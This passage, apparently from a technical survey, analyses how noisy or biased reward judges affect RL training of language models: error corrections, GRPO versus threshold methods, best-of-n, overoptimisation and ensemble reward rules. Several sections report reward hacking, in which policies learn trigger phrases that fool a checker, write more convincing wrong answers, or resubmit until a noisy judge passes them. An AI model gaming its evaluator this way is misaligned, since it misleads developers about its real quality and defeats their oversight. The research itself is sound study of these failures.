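| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The change of direction around J = 0 is clear, but Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up.

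In the two rows with J = 0.3, the run without false negatives did worse. The equation for dw/dt explains this better than the late-training formulas that Rad and colleagues connect it with, since those predict faster progress when there are no false negatives. For a prompt that the model solves 12.8% of the time, J/σ is about 1.56 with false negatives only and 0.68 with false positives only, so learning should start about 2.3 times as fast in the first case. False positives thus do more harm than false negatives on hard prompts, where most answers are wrong, and the order reverses once accuracy passes 50%.

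Gupta and Joshi view the disagreement similarly, concluding that random errors mostly slow learning but also lower final accuracy under a fixed budget or a KL penalty. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, uncorrected errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Restoring PPO-style clipping raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points in a short test, so some of the drop may come from the training setup.

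Other results in the survey show that J alone doesn't predict how much noise a model can tolerate. In one study, flipping the rewards of 40% of questions reduced Qwen2.5-7B's final score on mathematics problems only from 75.85% to 72.02%, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, although J was still 0.4. How the flips are spread across groups also matters. In another study, flipping up to 15% of whole groups did little harm, while flipping 10% of individual answers lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. With eight answers per group, flipping each answer with 10% probability leaves only 43% of groups free of errors.

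### Splitting a grade into thresholds

With grades from 1 to 10, one very low grade can also change the advantages of all the other answers. Suppose five answers deserve a 7 and three deserve an 8. Without noise, GRPO gives the 8s an advantage of 1.29 and the 7s −0.77. If the judge mistakenly gives one of the 7s a 1, the standard deviation rises from 0.48 to 2.18. The 8s then get 0.63 and the remaining 7s get 0.17, which shrinks the gap between them from 2.07 to 0.46. Training now reinforces the remaining 7s too, because their advantage is positive.

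Patel and colleagues try to limit this damage by splitting each grade into ten yes-or-no questions, from "is the grade at least 1?" to "is the grade at least 10?" Their method, ODRPO, subtracts the group average and divides by the standard deviation separately for each question, then adds up the results. The mistaken 1 changes the answers to the "at least 2" through "at least 7" questions. It doesn't change the answer to the "at least 8" question, which still contributes a gap of 2.07 between the 8s and the 7s.

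But the mistaken answer now fails six questions, and each one adds to its penalty. In GRPO, the gap between an 8 and a 7 is always one sixth (0.17) of the gap between a 7 and the mistaken 1. With a plain sum over the thresholds, that share falls to 0.11, so the mistaken grade has even more influence relative to the real difference.

Patel and colleagues therefore add weights. Their "Gini" scheme multiplies each threshold's contribution by √k × (0.1 + 4m(1 − m)), where k is the threshold and m is the fraction of the group that reaches it. This favours high thresholds and those that about half the answers reach, and it raises the share to 0.30. A second scheme also reduces the weight of thresholds below the group's median, which raises the share to 0.53. In this example, the weights limit the mistaken grade's influence more than the split itself does. If the 1 were correct, they would also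 weaken a useful warning.

In the main test, they trained Qwen2.5-7B for one pass over UltraFeedback, with eight answers per prompt and the judge from their repeat test. They then measured factual accuracy, general answer quality and instruction following on three benchmarks:

| Method | FACTS-grounding-v2 | Alpaca-Evals | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.190 | 0.569 | 0.648 |
| ODRPO, Gini | 0.201 | 0.571 | 0.653 |
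| ODRPO, Gini with median | 0.200 | 0.581 | 0.661 |

The better scheme raised the average score by about 2.5% in relative terms. Patel and colleagues report their largest relative gain on a single benchmark, 14.8%, on FACTS-grounding-v2, where scores are low to begin with. But when they built ODRPO on MaxRL, a method that divides by the group's average instead of its standard deviation, the Gini scheme lowered the IFEval score from 0.661 to 0.645.

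The method takes almost no extra computation, since it uses the same single grade per answer. Less damage from noise could explain the gains, but the factor √k also gives more weight to excellent answers, which might improve a policy even if the judge were perfectly consistent.

The split also has a theoretical advantage. With pass/fail rewards in a large group, GRPO's expected update is the gradient of 2 arcsin(√μ), where μ is the pass rate, so training has a well-defined objective. Patel and colleagues show that GRPO has no single objective of this kind when there are several grades. ODRPO's unweighted sum restores such an objective because each threshold is a pass/fail question.

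### Judging a judge by the policy it trains

The grading scale also affects how many answers receive the same score. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared judges that decide whether an answer meets a requirement with judges that rate from 0 to 10 how well it does so. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and scientific questions, with either a small or a larger model as the judge. A much stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained models.

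Ratings led to a better policy than yes-or-no verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, seven of the eight with the larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, and three of the eight with the smaller one, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Many differences were small. On one medical benchmark, for example, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.261 with verdicts from the larger judge and 0.269 with ratings. Its largest gain with that judge was from 0.557 to 0.589, on a science benchmark.

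The ratings from GPT-OSS-20B were less accurate than its yes-or-no verdicts in all four settings, judged against a majority vote of three stronger models. Zhang and colleagues attribute the better policies to fewer ties. Ratings reduced the proportion of tied pairs in all eight settings, and the proportion of groups in which every answer had the same reward in seven of them. GRPO learns nothing from a group with identical rewards, which fits Razin and colleagues' argument that accuracy isn't enough.

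Fewer ties don't prove more signal, because random grades also break ties. Ratings were more consistent than verdicts across five repeated calls in seven of eight settings, which is some evidence that randomness doesn't explain the fewer ties here. However, the measure of agreement had to be adapted for ratings, so the comparison isn't exact.

Zhang and colleagues also varied whether and when the judge explained its verdict. Giving the verdict before the explanation produced the best average policy score in 12 of 16 settings, counting ties for first place. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may otherwise write a faulty explanation and then follow it. Verdicts without explanations were the most repeatable but came first in only three settings, so choosing a training judge by repeatability alone would have led to the wrong option.

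### When errors depend on the answer

El Mansouri and colleagues allow the error rates to depend on the prompt but not on the answer in their theory, and they use one pair of rates for all prompts in their experiments. Using one pair causes errors when the true rates vary between prompts. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If this verifier accepts no wrong answers and the developer corrects for an average false-negative rate of 20%, the hardest problems get 0.51/0.8 = 64% of their proper weight and the easiest get 124%. Using separate rates for each difficulty level could fix this.

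Errors that depend on the answer are harder to deal with. Consider again a judge that a persuasive opening phrase can fool. Suppose it passes 80% of correct answers without the phrase, 90% of wrong answers with it and 5% of other wrong answers. If 6% of wrong answers contain the phrase, the overall false-positive rate is about 10%, so the usual correction applies. The mean rewards change as follows:

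| Answer | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, without the phrase | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, with the phrase | 0.90 | 1.14 |
| Wrong, without the phrase | 0.05 | −0.07 |

The wrong answer with the phrase still ranks first. The correction subtracts one constant and divides by another, so it cannot change the order of the mean scores when J is positive.

Rad and colleagues recommend estimating J early and warn that more training won't help if J is zero or negative. In this example J starts at about 0.7, which looks safe, but training favours the phrase from the first step. J falls to about 0.33 once half of the wrong answers contain the phrase, and to −0.1 when all of them do.

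Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled test by Egashira and colleagues in which the policy's accuracy depended heavily on whether it could find such a trick. When the checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the checker instead accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy didn't adopt a trick that worked only half the time, because its average reward was too low. In a case with a real LLM judge, 94.26% of the policy's outputs became just the phrase "Thought Process:".

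Cai and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this kind leave a bias that their formulas don't remove. They tested noise that violated their assumptions, including errors that depended on an answer's format, and report that both corrections still helped. That is plausible for errors that the policy can't easily exploit.

Measuring the error rates more often may not reveal the problem. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated theirs once, before training, using wrong answers they made by changing numbers in correct solutions or adding bugs to working programs. A policy may learn to write very different wrong answers. Cai and colleagues update their false-negative rate during training by using a small LLM verifier to recheck a random sample of rejected answers. That sample never includes wrong answers that the first checker accepted.

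## Picking the highest-scored answer: redrawn noise and fixed errors

In best-of-n, an answer can come first because it is good or because the scorer overrated it, so the winner's score is too high on average even if the scorer's errors average zero. If the scorer grades each answer once, redrawn noise and fixed errors of the same size do equal harm. Their effects differ once someone rescores the answers, trains a policy on the scores, or lets the policy resubmit.

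### How good the winner is

Suppose the true qualities of the n answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s², and the scorer adds an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance v. The scores then have variance s² + v. Let m be the expected maximum of n standard normal variables, which is 0.56 for n = 2, 1.03 for n = 4 and 1.77 for n = 16. The winner's expected score is

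m · √(s² + v).

Its expected quality is lower. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the average quality of answers with a particular score, which in this case is

E[quality | score] = score × s² / (s² + v).

The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality. Multiplying it by the winner's expected score gives

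winner's expected quality = m · s² / √(s² + v).

With n = 16 and s² = v = 1, the winner has an expected score of about 2.50 and an expected quality of about 1.25. A perfect scorer would pick an answer with an expected quality of 1.77. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the average overstatement is at most √(2v log n) for any errors with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Here the average overstatement is 1.25, below the limit of 2.35.

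The calculation is the same whether or not the error would recur on a second call. If the error is all redrawn noise, averaging four calls per answer cuts v to 0.25 and raises the winner's quality to about 1.58. If the error is all fixed, the quality stays at 1.25 regardless of the number of calls. If the error is half redrawn noise and half fixed, four calls raise the quality to about 1.39, and more calls can't raise it above 1.44.

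A perfect scorer would achieve m · s, and the winner's quality is s/√(s² + v) times that. This ratio is the correlation between score and quality among answers to the same prompt, so under these assumptions a scorer with a correlation of 0.7 achieves 70% of the possible gain for any n.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured both quantities. GPT-5 at temperature 0 graded four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chat models. Within prompts, its grades had a correlation of 0.27 with reference scores. Picking the highest grade achieved 21.0% of the possible gain over a random choice, compared with the 27% that the formula predicts. Ties probably explain some of the shortfall, since the judge gave both answers the same grade in about two thirds of pairs. Across all prompts, the correlation was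 0.47, but much of that came from agreement about which prompts had good answers in general, which doesn't help with choosing between answers to one prompt.

Repeating calls at temperature 0 would probably have changed little. Landesberg got a much larger improvement by asking the judge to compare two answers directly. On 7,000 pairs, this raised the share of the possible gain captured from 21.1% to 61.2%. However, 500 of the pairs were easy controls, and the benefit was less consistent in stricter tests with four answers. A fixed error may therefore stop recurring when the developer asks the judge a different question.

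A judge running at temperature 1 has more noise to remove. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, averaging eight calls raised GPT-5.4's accuracy at picking the best of four answers from 71.7% to 81.5%, and most of the gain came by the third call. But the test counts a tie as a mistake, and averaging also cut the tie rate from 20.4% to 4.5%. If every tie was between the right answer and one other, and a coin toss settled it, accuracy would be about 82% with one call and 84% with eight. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 nano, gained the most from averaging, at 19.1 points. With eight calls each, it still trailed GPT-5.4 mini by 7.8 points, and fixed errors probably explain most of that gap.

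Accuracy on pairs is a poor guide to accuracy in larger groups. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents did worse at picking a verified answer from a group with four to seven flawed alternatives than at comparing it with one. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because each extra alternative is another chance for an error to rank a flawed answer first. A judge with independent, normally distributed errors that picks the better answer in 80% of pairs would pick it only about 56% of the time against four equally flawed alternatives, and about 45% of the time against seven.

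### Scoring the winner again

A developer can find out how much of the winner's lead came from redrawn noise by scoring it again. In the example with 16 answers, the winner's first score averages 2.50. If the error is redrawn, an independent second score averages 1.25, because the second call has no reason to repeat the lucky error. If the error is fixed, the second score is the same as the first. In general, the average drop is

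m · v_redrawn / √(s² + v),

where v_redrawn is the part of v that changes from call to call. The developer can measure this drop without knowing any answer's true quality.

*The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), which repeated judgments 50 times per question, attributes 44.7% of the variance in its judges' scores to noise within the same judge. If that share also held among answers to one prompt, the highest-scored answer would lose about 45% of its lead over the group average when scored again. Some of the remaining 55% could still be fixed error.

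### What training does with each kind of error

When a policy trains on expected reward, redrawn noise drops out of the average update, as the earlier gradient calculation showed, but fixed errors remain. The closed-form solution to the KL-penalised objective, which reweights each answer by exp(mean score/β), shows how much they matter. With normal distributions, this reweighting raises average quality by s²/β. If there is also a fixed error with variance v, it raises the average error by v/β, and the policy moves further from its starting model:

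KL with redrawn noise = s² / (2β²),

KL with fixed error = (s² + v) / (2β²).

Suppose s² = v = 1 and the developer sets β so that the KL divergence is 2 nats in each case. With redrawn noise, the policy's mean score and quality both rise by 2. With fixed error, the mean score rises by 2.83 but quality rises by only 1.41, so a developer who looked only at scores would prefer the run that improved quality less.

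A single-valued scorer can therefore be exploitable, while one that gives different grades on every call can be safe for this kind of training if its mean scores are right. The formula assumes that the policy can adjust the probability of every answer separately, but a real policy learns patterns that many answers share. If a scorer gave every exact text its own random bonus, with no pattern to the bonuses, the policy would have little to learn from them, and they would cancel over many different answers, much as redrawn noise does. Training reinforces the fixed errors that go with something the policy can learn to produce, such as length, a confident opening or a plausible kind of mistake.

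*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives an example of plausible mistakes. Qwen3-4B answered school math problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained on pairs in which it had accepted one answer and rejected the other. Over three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% on average, while accuracy, measured against a separate answer key, stayed at about 20%. In one run, J, the gap between the pass rates of correct and wrong answers, fell from 0.31 to 0.06.

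Three results support the explanation that the policy had learned to write more convincing errors. Zhou gave the original, unchanged judge only wrong answers, and it accepted 65% of those written before training and 89% of those written after. When the training pairs instead came from the answer key, accuracy rose slightly and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed. The new errors also fooled judges from other model families.

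Zhou's answer format made the problem worse because it suppressed reasoning and kept accuracy low. The pass rate can exceed accuracy only when wrong answers pass, so the gap can't be larger than the share of wrong answers. When the policy could reason step by step, its accuracy started at 76% to 88% and the gap was only about 9 to 13 points.

Zhou also found that requiring the judge to commit to its own solution before using the policy's answer cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1.2%.

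### Resubmitting an answer until it passes

As the earlier example of resubmitting B showed, a policy can also exploit redrawn noise if it may try again and keep the best result. Suppose a judge passes a wrong answer on 10% of calls, independently each time. The chance of at least one pass in ten tries is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

With fixed errors, resubmitting the same text would give the same result. One wrong answer in ten would always pass and the rest would always fail, so a policy whose answer failed would have to write a different one.

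The earlier argument about expected reward doesn't help here, because the policy's action is now the whole series of submissions. That series earns an average reward of 0.65 for a wrong answer, although a single submission earns only 0.1.

If the judge passes correct answers on 80% of calls, more tries change the results as follows:

| Tries allowed | Correct answer passes | Wrong answer passes | Gap |
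|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 70 points |
| 2 | 96% | 19% | 77 points |
| 3 | 99% | 27% | 72 points |
| 10 | 100% | 65% | 35 points |

A second try makes the judge slightly more useful because it lets through more correct answers than wrong ones. Further tries mostly let through wrong answers. The developer can counter this by requiring two independent passes for each submission. A wrong answer then has a 1% chance of passing per submission and a 9.6% chance over ten submissions, while a correct answer still passes almost every time.

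Saving the first verdict would also stop the policy from resubmitting an identical text, but the policy could change one word and get a new verdict. Setting the temperature to 0 is also only a partial solution, since some judges still vary at that setting. In *The Coin Flip Judge*, the average flip rate for pairwise verdicts was 14%. If that is the chance that a call contradicts the judge's usual verdict, an agent that keeps asking until its answer wins would overturn an unfavourable verdict within five calls 53% of the time.

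### Preference pairs from the highest and lowest scores

Some developers score several answers to a prompt and train the policy to prefer the highest-scored one over the lowest. Choosing the extremes makes it less likely that the preferred answer is the worse one. In the normal example with s² = v = 1, the higher-scored of two random answers is worse 25% of the time. For the highest- and lowest-scored of 16 answers, this falls to between 1% and 2%.

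However, the highest- and lowest-scored answers differ by about 5.0 points on average, of which 2.5 is quality and 2.5 is error. If the error is redrawn each time the judge scores an answer, it doesn't correspond to anything in the two texts, so the policy can't learn it. But if the judge always favours long answers, the preferred answers will tend to be longer and the policy will learn to write more.

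Redrawn noise can still mislead when some answers have more of it than others. Take a group with four copies each of the earlier answers A (always 7) and B (usually 8, sometimes 2), where training uses the highest- and lowest-scored answers as a pair. In 84% of groups, both are copies of B, so the model learns nothing from the pair. In 13%, every copy of B scores 8 and the pair favours B over A. In fewer than 3%, every copy of B scores 2 and the pair favours A. Training would therefore favour B, despite its lower mean score. Averaging scores over enough calls before choosing the pair would put A first.

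In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (2025), Zhang, Shen and colleagues kept only the best- and worst-scored answers for reinforcement learning on code and mathematics. To choose which answers to keep, they grouped answers with similar rewards and measured how well the average reward predicted the average true score. The R², the share of variance explained, was 0.952 for the best and worst answers, 0.886 for all answers, and 0.454 for the best answers alone. They concluded that the reward model is more reliable at the extremes.

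But R² also depends on how widely the scores are spread. In the normal example with 16 answers, the scorer is equally error-prone everywhere, yet R² for individual answers is about 0.77 for the best and worst, 0.50 for all of them and 0.23 for the best alone. Their results have the same order, so the R² values don't show that the reward model was more accurate at the extremes. Their method improved the trained models by 7.9% on one programming benchmark and 10.0% on a harder one, but that could be because widely separated scores make better training examples.

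### When more optimisation lowers true quality

In the normal example, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so a fixed error wastes some of the optimisation but never makes the final answer worse. Gao and colleagues found that real reward models behave differently.

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward because human ratings would have been too expensive. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher, and they trained smaller reward models on these labels. They used the small models to select answers by best-of-n or to train a policy, and scored the results with the large model. Neither the labels nor the reward models had judge noise. As optimisation increased, the true score first rose and then fell, which they call overoptimisation.

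They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting model, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the weight of the KL penalty). They chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. By this formula, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at n = 19, the whole gain would be gone at about n = 8,100.

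Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors can't produce such a fall. They attribute it mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, even when they are far too long.

In Gao and colleagues' tests, a KL penalty didn't improve the trade-off. The true score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. They also found that more preference data helped, but they had no clear formula for how much.

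Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. For normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation s, they prove that no method can gain more than

s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that any given answer is a candidate for a new prompt. The limit from K equals the gain of s√(2K) that training achieved earlier when all the error was redrawn. The limit from M exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data give no reason to prefer any answer outside them. Doubling the number of comparisons adds only about 0.7 to the logarithm, so it justifies only about 0.7 nats more KL divergence.

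They tested the dependence on M using a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward, 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n with n up to 8,192. For their smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest true score, compared with 57.1% for M itself. A formula using log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so this result alone doesn't establish the exact shape of the dependence. In another test, they drew noisy labels once, which flipped 33.6% of the labels, and kept them throughout training. Random noise in the labels then became fixed error in the reward model. The same formula still fitted well, with R² between about 0.95 and 0.96.

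Both studies used a model in place of human judgment. Aouad and colleagues also simulated KL-penalised training by reweighting existing answers instead of training a policy.

### Errors with heavy tails

Errors that are unrelated to quality can also make more optimisation harmful if a few of them are enormous. Suppose a scorer is perfect except for a bug that affects one answer in 1,000, whatever its quality, and adds a random bonus of between 100 and 1,000 points. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, the winner's expected quality is:

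| n | Chance that the group contains an affected answer | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.74 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | about 0 |

With 10,000 answers, the winner is almost certainly the one with the largest bonus, and its quality is no better than average. If the bug affected answers at random on each call, rescoring the top answers would reveal it, but if it always affected the same answers, a policy could learn to write them.

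*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail to protect against such errors if they make the score heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential function. A policy can then achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model, while its true quality stays at about the starting model's level.

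For example, suppose the error exceeds any value t above 1 with probability 1/t². Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million answers and average 2,000. A policy that raises their frequency to 1% increases the average error by about 20, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. Raising the frequency of errors above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 has about the same effect, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015. If the error is normal with variance 1, raising its average by 20 requires a KL divergence of 200.

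Kwa and colleagues also consider light-tailed errors, whose extreme values are much rarer. They prove that if these errors are independent of quality and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, as in the normal example. But they doubt that errors are independent in practice. The theorem about heavy tails doesn't need independence, though it shows only that bad policies with high scores exist. Whether training finds one depends on the training process.

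They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for texts that the larger model overrated. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.026 points, and its KL divergence from the starting model would be about 13 because the starting model was extremely unlikely to write that text. These tests don't cover later reward models or rewards from other sources, such as measured running times.

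Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents this failure, so it doesn't occur with pass/fail scores or grades from 1 to 10. The policy can still exploit ordinary fixed errors in these scores. Zhou's judge could only accept or reject answers, and the policy still learned to get its wrong answers accepted.

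## Turning an ensemble's several scores into one reward

Training a reward model twice on the same comparisons produces two functions whose fixed errors partly differ. An ensemble uses this difference, because when one member overrates an answer, the others may not. The developer has to choose a rule for combining the members' scores. If the members and the rule are fixed, the ensemble is also a single-valued function, unless the rule involves randomness.

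### How retrained models come to differ

Training a reward model is partly random, because the layer that outputs the score starts with random weights and the software shuffles the comparisons. Developers often stop after one or two passes over the data to avoid overfitting, so the early differences this creates between models can survive. The data also cover few of the answers that a policy might write, and models that fit the data equally well can disagree about the rest.

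*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) measured how much reward models vary with the random seed. The researchers pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies at each size differed only in the seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. The researchers then trained five reward models from each copy, giving 25 per task and size. These 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

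The models' choices differed far more than their accuracy. When two of the largest models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they agreed 57% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run and 40% of the time if they didn't. Random picks would agree about 6% of the time. Some of these disagreements may be near-ties, but the scores also differed. When a model picked the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Models from other pretraining runs gave the same winners only 2.35, so about a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared. Models from the same run gave them 2.63, which suggests that some errors come from pretraining and that more fine-tuning runs would not remove them.

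Ensemble members can give different scores even when they share nearly all their weights. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, attached ten linear output layers to one partly trained reward model with 2 billion parameters, froze everything else, and trained the layers on the same set of about 50,000 comparisons. For preferred answers in four test sets, the median variance of the ten scores was above 3, a standard deviation of at least 1.7 points. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 1.7 gives an answer an 85% chance of winning. Part of this spread may be harmless, since each layer can add its own constant to all the scores for a prompt without changing the gaps between them. But the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer also varied from layer to layer.

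### Constants that change the ranking

The free constant does no harm in a single reward model, but it can change the ranking in an ensemble. Suppose member 1 scores A two points above B, and member 2 scores B one point above A. If each member's scores average zero, member 1 gives A 1 and B −1, while member 2 gives A −0.5 and B 0.5. Taking the minimum gives A −0.5 and B −1, which ranks A higher. Adding 10 to both of member 1's scores doesn't change its predictions, but the minimum then always comes from member 2, which ranks B higher. The mean puts A half a point ahead in both cases, because adding a constant to one member's scores raises every answer's mean by the same amount.

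Medians and variances across members also depend on the constants. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to the square of r(x, preferred) + r(x, rejected). This penalty pulls the scores of each pair towards an average of zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, describes this step as crucial and often overlooked.

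### Rules for combining the scores

Suppose five reward models score the two answers from the earlier example. All five give A a 7. Three give B an 8 and two give it a 2. Each model would repeat its score on every call, so the spread in B's scores now comes from differences between functions instead of random sampling.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three rules for combining the scores. The simplest is the mean, which gives B a score of 5.6. Averaging reduces errors that differ between members, but one very wrong member can still make a bad answer win. If four members give an answer 0 and the fifth gives it 50, its mean is 10, which is higher than A's 7.

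Taking the minimum gives B a 2. An answer then earns a high reward only if every member scores it highly, so an answer that exploits flaws in some members still gets a low reward if one member scores it correctly. However, each added member makes it more likely that a good answer will get a low reward because one member underrates it. If the members' errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the minimum of five averages 1.16σ below the true quality. This doesn't affect the comparison between two answers with the same σ, but it penalises an answer on which the members disagree more than usual.

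Coste and colleagues also tested the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance. With λ = 0.5, B gets 5.6 − 0.5 × 8.64 = 1.28, lower than any member's score. The best λ depends on the scale, because multiplying all scores by 10 multiplies the mean by 10 but the variance by 100. The rule can also lower an answer's reward when a member raises its score. If one member raises its score for B from 8 to 12, the mean rises to 6.4 but the variance rises to 15.04, so the reward falls from 1.28 to −1.12. Eisenstein and colleagues instead subtracted the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the scores. Their rule would give B 5.6 − 2.94 = 2.66.

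Picking one member at random for every call takes a fifth of the mean rule's scoring compute. B's scores then behave exactly like those of the noisy judge in the original example. The expected policy gradient is the same as with the mean rule, but each of B's scores has an extra variance of 8.64. As with a noisy judge, the two rules are no longer equivalent in best-of-n or after division by a group's standard deviation. In group-relative training, a member's constant for the prompt cancels if the software uses that member for the whole group, but if it picks a new member for each answer, the differences between constants add noise to the advantages.

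One can also average the members' weights and run the result as a single reward model, which again needs only one evaluation. For linear output layers on a shared network, like Banerjee and Gopalan's, this is the same as averaging the scores, because each score is a weighted sum of the same features φ(x, y). This isn't true of deeper networks. In a toy network whose score is a × b × φ, members with weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function, but their average has weights (0, 0) and scores everything 0. Averaging weights is therefore safer for members that start from the same pretrained network and stay close to it, and Eisenstein and colleagues note that published work on the method had used only such members. A single averaged model also no longer shows where the members disagreed, as Hahami and colleagues point out.

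### One formula for several rules

Hahami and colleagues derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from one formula. They treat the members' scores as draws from a distribution p(r | x, y) and look for the single number that should replace r(x, y) in the KL-penalised objective. They arrive at an optimistic version and a pessimistic one:

optimistic reward = β log E[exp(r/β)],

pessimistic reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

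where E is the average over members.

The optimistic version comes from treating reinforcement learning as a problem of inference. Let O be the event that an answer is optimal, and assume that its probability is exp(r/β), after shifting the rewards so that the highest possible one is 0. If r is uncertain, the probability of O is the average, E[exp(r/β)]. Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, then gives

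P(y | x, O) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · E[exp(r/β)].

Maximizing the usual objective with a reward r̃ gives a policy proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r̃/β). This matches the policy proportional to π_ref(y | x) · E[exp(r/β)] if exp(r̃/β) = E[exp(r/β)]. Taking logarithms gives the optimistic formula, r̃ = β log E[exp(r/β)].

For the pessimistic version, imagine an adversary who may replace p with any other distribution Q over the scores, but who pays β times the KL divergence between them:

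pessimistic reward = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

Write Z for E[exp(−r/β)] and let Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / Z, which moves probability towards low scores. Substituting this definition shows that

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log Z.

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The adversary therefore chooses Q*, which leaves −β log Z. For answer B with β = 1, the adversary raises the probability of a score of 2 from 0.4 to 0.996. This lowers the expected score to 2.02, and adding the penalty of 0.89 for changing the probabilities gives a pessimistic reward of 2.91.

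Expanding the logarithm for large β gives

pessimistic reward = mean − variance/(2β) + smaller terms,

and the optimistic version has a plus sign before the variance. As β grows, the correction vanishes and leaves the mean. As β shrinks towards zero, the lowest score dominates the average of exp(−r/β), which leaves the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, all the smaller terms vanish, and the pessimistic reward is exactly the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ = 1/(2β). For B, the results are:

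| β | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.95 | 2.09 | −37.60 |
| 1 | 7.49 | 2.91 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 6.73 | 4.19 | 4.16 |
| 10 | 6.01 | 5.16 | 5.17 |
| 100 | 5.64 | 5.56 | 5.56 |

A's reward is 7 throughout, so B overtakes it only under the optimistic formula, and only if β is below about 2.1.

The approximation is good for large β but fails badly for small β, because B's scores form two clusters instead of a bell curve. Hahami and colleagues show the same failure in an ensemble of ten, where eight members score an answer highly and two don't. They still recommend the approximation as the default for small ensembles, since one can learn little about a distribution's finer shape from five scores. Even a variance estimated from five normally distributed scores has a relative error of about 71%. They compute the variance by dividing by the number of members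 minus one, which gives B a variance of 10.8 and lowers its reward at β = 1 from 1.28 to 0.2. The exact formula is safer when β is small. Applied to the five scores, it has its own sampling error, but its result always stays between the lowest and highest scores and never falls when a member's score rises.

### An added attitude to risk

The usual objective depends on the members only through each answer's mean score, so it doesn't call for either formula. It maximizes the expected score, averaged over the policy's answers and over the members, minus a KL penalty that doesn't depend on the scores. The best policy is therefore proportional to π_ref · exp(mean/β). If A and B are equally likely at the start and β = 1, this policy gives B 20% of the time. The optimistic formula raises B's share to 62%, and the pessimistic one lowers it to less than 2%.

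Both formulas therefore add an attitude to risk that the expected reward doesn't contain. In the optimistic derivation, it comes from assuming that an answer is optimal with probability exp(r/β), which gives a chance of a very high score more weight than it has in the mean. The adversary introduces it in the pessimistic derivation.

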